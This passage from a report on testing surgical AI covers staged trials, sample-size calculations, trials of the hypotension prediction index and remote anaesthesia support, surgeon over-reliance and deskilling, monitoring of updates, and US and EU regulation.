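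A surgical program could go further and advise on only one decision, such as whether to convert to open surgery when scar tissue hides the duct. The team would make all the other decisions as before, so the ratios for those decisions would equal 1. If surgeons' past choices matched the program's half the time, a set of records as large as the Florida test set would contain about 7,900 matching operations and 160 deaths, instead of 42 operations and perhaps no deaths. Confounding could still distort the comparison. A trial that randomly assigned the advice would prevent this, and the records would help researchers decide whether to run the trial and how many patients to enroll.

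## What trials and monitoring would have to show

Testing a promising policy on new patients exposes them to a system that nobody has proved safe, so investigators should expand its role gradually and decide beforehand which results would make them stop testing.

### Four stages of testing

Zhao proposes an "evidence ladder" for reinforcement learning in healthcare. On the first four rungs, researchers define the decision, check whether past records can support a comparison, estimate the policy's value and test it under changed conditions. The last two rungs are studies of new patients and monitoring after launch. The ladder is one researcher's proposal, but it fits well with two earlier expert consensus frameworks.

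IDEAL, published in 2009, describes five stages for developing and testing a new operation. A few patients have it first (Idea), a small team refines it (Development), and more surgeons learn it and settle on a common method (Exploration). A trial, usually randomised, then compares it with standard surgery (Assessment), and registries follow patients for years (Long-term study). DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline, covers the first live use of AI that advises clinicians. Investigators who follow it report how often users agreed with the system, what errors occurred, how users' performance changed with practice and whether anyone altered the software during the study.

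For a surgical AI, these frameworks suggest four stages after the work on past records.

| Stage | Question | Result that should stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Does the advice make sense for today's patients, using data as they arrive? | Experts judge some of the advice dangerous, or a simple rule does as well |
| Supervised use | Can a trained team use the system safely? | Surgeons fail to catch bad advice in time |
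| Randomised trial | Do patients do better with the system than without it? | More deaths or disability, or no benefit that justifies the risk |
| Monitoring | Does the benefit last, and does it extend to other hospitals? | Harm that persists after staff restore the previous version |

A silent trial can reveal faults that don't show up in past records. For example, the records may list a blood test under the time the nurse drew the sample, even though the result reached the operating room 40 minutes later. A program trained on those records would rely on results that aren't available yet during surgery. But a silent trial can't show whether the program's advice helps patients, because nobody acts on it.

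Silent testing also works less well for a robot than for an adviser. A robot's software can calculate its next movement while the surgeon operates, but once the surgeon does something different, the tissue is no longer in the state the robot's movement would have produced. Tests on organs outside the body and on animals therefore have to provide more of the evidence.

Developers can change the program during supervised use, but they should freeze it before the randomised trial. Otherwise, the result will reflect a mixture of versions, and hospitals may later use one that few trial patients were treated with.

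### How many patients a mortality trial needs

Suppose 2 percent of patients die with usual care, and investigators want to rule out a rise of half a percentage point with the new system. The number of patients needed in each group is approximately

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 7.85 / 0.005² ≈ 12,300,

where p is the usual death rate and d is the rise to rule out. The 1.96 means that a system that really raises mortality by half a point has only a 2.5 percent chance of passing. The 0.84 gives a system that makes no difference an 80 percent chance of passing. The two groups together need about 24,600 patients.

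A system that passed the trial could still cause almost one extra death in every 200 operations. Halving the rise in the death rate that the trial must rule out would quadruple its size, to about 49,000 patients per group. Showing a benefit can require even more patients, with about 73,000 per group needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 2.0 to 1.8 percent.

The next table shows the size of a trial that could rule out a 25 percent relative rise in deaths.

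| Usual death rate | Rise to rule out | Patients per group | Expected deaths per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.125 points | 50,000 | 250 |
| 2% | 0.5 points | 12,300 | 246 |
| 8% | 2 points | 2,900 | 231 |

A trial's precision depends on the number of deaths in much the same way as a program's learning does, so the number needed hardly changes from one operation to another. Emergency laparotomy, with a death rate of about 8 percent, is therefore much more practical for a mortality trial than gallbladder removal.

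A system that advises on only one decision is harder to test. Surgeons fail to obtain the critical view in about one in ten gallbladder removals, so finding 24,600 patients in whom the decision arises would take about 246,000 operations. A trial that enrolled every gallbladder patient would have to be even larger, because if the advice matters to only a tenth of them, its average effect is a tenth as large, and detecting it takes about 100 times as many patients.

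### Other outcomes and trial designs

A *composite outcome* counts patients who have at least one of several bad results, such as death, a stroke or kidney injury. If 12 percent of patients have such an outcome, a trial with about 3,800 patients per group could detect a fall to 10 percent. But the most common result usually has the most influence on the total, and it may be the least serious. In POISE, the main composite outcome improved while deaths rose, so investigators should report each part separately and treat a rise in deaths as a reason to stop. Days alive and at home have a similar weakness, because the score treats a death as equivalent to some amount of slower recovery.

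A proxy outcome such as blood pressure can make a trial much smaller, but it needs stronger support than a correlation with survival. Patients with low pressure die more often partly because the sickest patients have low pressure. A series of randomised trials would justify using blood pressure in place of survival if the treatments that improved pressure most also saved the most lives.

Most of that evidence is missing. *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (Zhao, 2026) cites a trial in which higher blood pressure targets during surgery did not reduce cardiovascular events. In POISE-3, also cited there, a strategy for avoiding low pressure and one for avoiding high pressure led to similar rates of vascular complications. But in INPRESS, an earlier trial, high-risk patients given individual targets had less organ dysfunction, so blood pressure may still matter for some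 patients.

Investigators can also randomise groups of patients instead of individuals. In a *cluster trial*, some hospitals use the system and others do not, which stops surgeons from applying what they learn from it to patients in the comparison group. Patients at the same hospital tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. The required number of patients grows by a factor of

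1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of patients per hospital and ρ measures how alike their results are. With 500 patients per hospital and ρ at 0.002, the factor is about 2, and the trial of 24,600 patients becomes one of about 49,000.

In a *cluster crossover* trial, each hospital alternates between the two approaches and so acts as its own comparison. Consultant360's *Restricting Intraoperative Benzodiazepines During Cardiac Surgery Does Not Significantly Reduce Delirium* describes one with nearly 20,000 heart surgery patients. Delirium affected 14.0 percent of patients when hospitals restricted these sedatives and 14.9 percent when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The design suits surgical AI less well than a drug policy that staff can easily reverse, because surgeons keep what they learned from the system after the hospital switches it off.

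Registries can make large trials affordable by recording outcomes that hospitals already collect. They provide a fair comparison only if investigators assign the system at random. Comparing hospitals that bought it with those that did not would reintroduce the differences in patients and care that made past records unreliable.

### The hypotension prediction index

The hypotension prediction index, made by Edwards Lifesciences, is one of the most thoroughly tested AI systems in the operating room. It uses the shape of the arterial pressure wave to calculate a number from 0 to 100. A high number is a warning that mean arterial pressure will soon fall below 65 mm Hg for at least a minute, so that the anaesthetist can give fluid or a drug first.

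Several small randomised trials reported less hypotension when anaesthetists used the Hypotension Prediction Index. They include *Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension*, *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* and *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy*. The first two measured how far blood pressure fell below 65 mm Hg, averaged over the whole operation. Ten minutes at 55 mm Hg during a 200-minute operation would score 10 × 10 / 200 = 0.5 mm Hg.

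| Patients in the trial | Measure of low pressure (median) | With the index | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, general anaesthesia | Average depth | 0.02 mm Hg | 0.37 mm Hg |
| 99, moderate- or high-risk surgery | Average depth | 0.16 mm Hg | 0.50 mm Hg |
| 75, major face, mouth or throat surgery | Total duration | 7 minutes | 46 minutes |

In the trial with 99 patients, the index group also had more high blood pressure and received more phenylephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. A reward based only on low blood pressure would not have accounted for these drawbacks.

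In *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025) cite a meta-analysis in which using the index reduced time with low blood pressure by an average of ten minutes. They tested whether using it also protects patients' kidneys by randomly assigning 917 patients at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan to care guided by the index or to their hospital's usual care.

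| Outcome | With the index (459 patients) | Usual care (458 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days | 28 (6.1%) | 32 (7.0%) |
| Any complication | 146 (31.9%) | 136 (29.7%) |
| Death within 30 days | 5 (1.1%) | 4 (0.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The 95 percent interval for the relative risk of kidney injury runs from 0.54 to 1.49, so the index could have prevented almost half of the injuries or increased them by half. Detecting a true fall from 7.0 to 6.1 percent would take nearly 12,000 patients per group.

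The investigators did not collect blood pressure readings during surgery or record how closely staff followed the treatment plan. The trial therefore cannot show whether patients in the index group had just as much low pressure as the others, or had less without any benefit to their kidneys. A smaller trial by Habicher and colleagues, described in *Year in Review 2025*, provides some evidence for the second explanation. Among its 150 lung surgery patients, the index reduced low pressure, but 6.7 percent of the index group had kidney injury, compared with 4.2 percent under standard care. There were only eight injuries in total, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

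The reduction in low pressure also depends on people acting on the alerts. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* describes a pilot trial of 214 patients by Maheshwari and colleagues in which using the index did not reduce low pressure. The investigators suggested that anaesthetists had not followed the alerts because the warnings came too late, the treatment plan was too complicated or staff ignored the warnings.

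Some reviewers are more optimistic. *Artificial Intelligence in Anaesthesiology* cites systematic reviews as evidence that the index may improve clinical outcomes as well as blood pressure. The trial by Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues was too small to rule that out, but neither it nor the smaller trials support the claim that the index prevents deaths or kidney injury.

Researchers also dispute how well the index predicts hypotension. According to *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index*, the original validation gave it an accuracy score of 0.95 for warnings 15 minutes ahead, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the developers counted pressures below 65 mm Hg as low and those above 75 as normal, and left out those in between.

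Suppose that on 100 occasions a patient's blood pressure is 70, and on 20 of them it falls below 65 within 15 minutes. The developers keep those 20 as examples of approaching low pressure, but discard the other 80 because they accept only readings above 75 as examples of stable pressure. In the remaining data, a pressure of 70 always leads to low pressure. A program can then score very well on that data by raising an alarm whenever the pressure is below 75, but in real patients 80 of the 100 alarms at a pressure of 70 would be false.

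*AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* reports signs that the index learned something similar. In 100 patients, the index had a rank correlation of 0.99 with current blood pressure, so it added little to what the monitor already showed. If that is right, the trials may mainly have tested earlier treatment with a detailed plan. Comparing the index with a simple alarm at 70 or 75 mm Hg, using the same treatment plan for both, would show whether the index itself adds any benefit.

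Better prediction would not necessarily produce better alerts either. In *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden*, Zhao used records of 3,423 operations to forecast how much low blood pressure each patient would have in the next 15 minutes. On the main measure, the learned model's error was 22 percent lower than a forecast based on the current pressure. But how well the model warned of low pressure depended on the rule for triggering an alert. A silent trial should therefore test the alerts staff would receive, including how often they are false.

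### Predictions and remote support for anaesthetists

Two trials at Washington University in St. Louis tested broader support. *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports one of them, ORACLE, in which 89 clinicians estimated the risk of death and kidney injury for 5,071 surgical patients. The investigators randomly assigned whether the clinician saw a machine learning prediction first.

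| Measure | With the prediction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model on death | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy for death | 0.793 | 0.780 |
| Agreement with the model on kidney injury | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy for kidney injury | 0.734 | 0.688 |

An agreement score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is what chance would produce. Accuracy is the probability that the clinician assigned a higher risk to a patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. Clinicians clearly moved towards the model, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The result for kidney injury came close to significance (P = 0.06), so a modest benefit remains possible. Increased agreement is a poor sign of success, because clinicians who trusted a wrong model would also agree with it more.

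The TECTONICS trial tested whether remote support for anaesthetists during surgery changed patient outcomes. A remote team of anaesthesia staff watched live data from the operating rooms, using automated alerts and machine learning predictions to help find patients at risk. They reviewed treatment plans and sent advice to the anaesthetists in the rooms. Each day, a computer randomly assigned every operating room to this support or to usual care. *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes* (King, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 71,927 patients.

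| Outcome | Remote support | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Respiratory failure | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Kidney injury | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Delirium in intensive care | 32.6% | 32.1% |

The 95 percent interval for the relative risk of death runs from 0.87 to 1.16. At a death rate of 1.8 percent, the upper end means an increase of about 0.3 percentage points, so the trial rules out the half-point rise in the earlier calculation. This is good evidence that the service did not cause many deaths. The trial also shows that one large hospital can complete a mortality trial in three and a half years.

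The absence of a benefit is harder to interpret, because few patients' care could have changed. The remote team contacted operating rooms about alerts for about 6.5 percent of patients in the support group. Even if those patients had four times the average risk and contact halved their deaths, total deaths would have fallen by 13 percent, at the edge of the interval. In a sample of cases, anaesthetists followed about half of the recommendations. The team also reviewed plans for many more patients, but an exploratory comparison found no benefit for them.

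Usual care may have improved as well. Many of the hospital's anaesthesia staff took turns on the remote team, and an anaesthetist who received a reminder about one patient could apply it to the next, even if that patient was in the usual-care group. The trial was therefore a fair test of adding this service to a hospital whose staff already knew it well, but not of AI advice that reaches every operating room and that staff usually follow.

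The remote team was partly meant to reduce *alert fatigue*, in which staff receive so many warnings that they stop responding. *An Intraoperative Telemedicine Program to Improve Perioperative Quality Measures*, which describes the pilot trial, argues that clinicians could reduce this fatigue by filtering the alerts. A surgical AI without such a filter could find more problems and still have less effect.

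### Video guidance

A trial of software that watches the surgeon's camera would also have to measure either a rare outcome or a proxy for it. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* lists the datasets of recorded operations used to develop tools that mark safe zones for dissection. Good performance on recordings shows that the software can recognise anatomy, but not whether surgeons injure fewer ducts when they see its markings.

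If bile duct injuries occur in 0.4 percent of gallbladder removals, a trial would need about 11,700 patients per group to detect a reduction by half. A trial would need only about 430 per group to detect a rise from 90 to 95 percent in the share of operations with a clear critical view. The smaller trial is a reasonable early step because the view is directly connected to the injury. Surgeons, not the software, should judge the view from unmarked video, without knowing which group each patient was in.

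### Testing the surgeon and the system together

A surgeon and an AI program treat the patient together, under what Zhao calls a joint human–AI policy. Surgeons may accept, change, delay or ignore the program's advice, so the same program can have very different effects in different teams. Suppose a program advises on 1,000 difficult operations and is wrong in 50 of them. Surgeons avoid a mistake if they override it in any of those 50 cases, but make one if they override it in any of the other 950.

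| Team | Wrong advice overridden | Correct advice overridden | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 0% | 0% | 50 |
| Overrides selectively | 80% | 2% | 10 + 19 = 29 |
| Distrusts the program | 80% | 10% | 10 + 95 = 105 |

If the surgeons would have made 80 mistakes without the program, it helps the first two teams and harms the third. Testing the program without surgeons would have predicted 50 mistakes for every team.

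The main analysis should compare all patients assigned to the system, including those whose surgeons overrode its advice, with all patients assigned to usual care. Surgeons are more likely to override the advice in unusual or difficult cases, so leaving those patients out would make the system's results look better and hide any harm caused by distraction or delay.

Over-reliance is difficult to study in patients because nobody should deliberately give a surgeon dangerous advice during an operation, but investigators can do so in a simulator. If surgeons notice nearly every unclear duct when working alone but miss many when the program describes the view as clear, the project should not go beyond supervised use until the developers have changed how the program presents advice.

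*Micro-randomised trials* can show which advice helps. At each suitable moment in an operation, the software randomly decides whether to show its advice, so the patient isn't assigned to one group for the whole operation. An operation with 16 such moments provides 16 comparisons of, for example, blood pressure over the next few minutes. Researchers developed these trials for health apps, and Zhao recommends them where risks permit. The design can't show which piece of advice affected survival, and withholding an urgent warning would be unethical.

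Surgeons may also lose skills that they no longer practise. Some evidence of this comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to detect growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised, and the mix of patients may have changed, but the drop is large enough to deserve attention.

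If surgeons lose skill, a surgical AI could look better than it is. In a crossover trial, surgeons who have come to depend on the system might perform worse when the hospital switches it off, and the investigators would count the difference as a benefit of the system. The investigators should therefore also compare the results with those of surgeons who have never used the system, and regularly test its users without it.

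### Advice, drug pumps and robots

Zhao argues that a system needs more evidence when its actions take effect faster and are harder to reverse. A system that advises converting to open surgery gives the surgeon time to disagree. It needs a silent trial, a study of how surgeons respond and, if its developers claim that it improves survival, a trial that measures survival.

A program that controls a drug pump can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. A 2014 study cited in Zhao's review used reinforcement learning to control propofol, an anaesthetic drug, in human volunteers. Before such a program treats patients, its developers should show what it does when a sensor slips off, a line is blocked or the patient suddenly bleeds. Separate software should limit the dose whatever the program recommends, and the anaesthetist must be able to take over at once. The drug's effect appears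 within minutes, so supervised use can quickly test whether the program keeps patients stable, but measuring the program's effect on kidney injury and death would still require a large trial.

A robot that cuts a duct by itself needs the strongest evidence, because a surgeon may not have time to intervene. Shahid and colleagues name the three FDA-cleared robots at Level 3 autonomy: iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0 for prostate biopsy, TSolution One for joint replacement and ARTAS iX for hair transplants. None of them dissects soft tissue around a hidden duct, so they are of limited help as precedents.

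If a robot completes n operations without a serious failure, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its true failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that it cuts the wrong duct in fewer than one operation in 1,000 would take about 3,000 operations without such an injury, or about 4,700 if one occurred. SRT-H's eight successes on organs outside the body are a useful start, but far too few to show this.

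Developers can learn more from each test by seeking out rare situations. Suppose one patient in 100 has an unusual duct, and the robot fails in 20 percent of those patients. Investigators would expect two such failures in 1,000 ordinary operations, but 40 in 200 simulated operations that all include the unusual duct. Multiplying the 20 percent failure rate by the frequency of the condition gives an overall risk of this failure of 0.2 percent, or one operation in 500.

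This calculation works only for hazards that someone thought to include and that the simulator reproduces accurately. Zhao warns that a mathematical worst case offers false comfort if it leaves out the change that occurs. A robot should therefore begin with steps that a surgeon can stop and repair, such as holding tissue aside. A surgeon should confirm the anatomy before the robot cuts a duct, until the evidence justifies removing that check.

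### Monitoring and updates

A system that passes a trial may become unsafe later if the hospital replaces its cameras, begins to treat older patients or adopts a new drug. A hospital that monitored only deaths would be slow to notice. If a system raised mortality from a known rate of 2 percent to 2.5 percent, the hospital would need about 6,600 operations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. At the pace of the Florida hospital, that would take ten months, with 33 extra deaths in the meantime.

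Staff should therefore monitor faster signals as well. Zhao lists changes in the system's actions, in how often clinicians override it, and in the quality of its data, along with outcomes for different groups of patients. If a program normally recommends a drug to raise blood pressure in 30 percent of intervals, and the figure rises to 45 percent the week after the hospital installs new monitors, staff can suspend it without waiting for data on deaths. Faster signals can't replace the count of deaths, though, because a system could keep giving the same advice after that advice has become wrong.

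An update can change the policy even if the prediction model stays the same. In trials of the hypotension prediction index, the threshold for treatment ranged from 70 to 85. A lower threshold leads to earlier treatment, but also to more false alarms and more drug use. A manufacturer that changed the threshold would be offering a different treatment, and the earlier trials might no longer apply.

Hospitals can run a new version beside the old one without acting on its output. If the two differ on 2 percent of 10,000 decisions, specialists can examine those 200 without reviewing the rest. Small differences in low-risk advice may need no further trial, but a new version that cuts tissue earlier should return to supervised use. Developers also have to be careful when they retrain the program on recent operations, because if surgeons have been following its advice, the new records contain few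 examples of the alternatives and may only reinforce what it already recommends.

### What regulators require

In the United States, the FDA clears many surgical devices if the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This often requires performance tests but no trial of patients' survival. The agency demands more clinical evidence for the highest-risk devices. It authorised the hypotension prediction index in 2018, years before Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues tested whether the index prevented kidney injury.

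In the US, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from device regulation if the clinicians can check the basis of its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals, so a program that interprets surgical video or a pressure wave is still a medical device. A manufacturer that plans to update its device can submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which states the intended changes and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This is a sensible way to handle small improvements, provided the planned tests include the rare cases in which an update could do harm.

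In the European Union, manufacturers of most such devices must satisfy a *notified body*, an organisation that governments authorise to assess medical devices. They must provide clinical evidence of safety and performance, monitor the device after sale and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

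Neither the US nor the EU generally requires a randomised trial of survival before a hospital can use surgical AI, so hospitals have to ask for more evidence themselves. Zhao proposes that developers publish an "evidence card" for each system, stating the highest stage of testing the system has reached, who can override it and what would trigger its withdrawal. A hospital could require this card before buying a system and limit the system's authority to the level its developers have tested.
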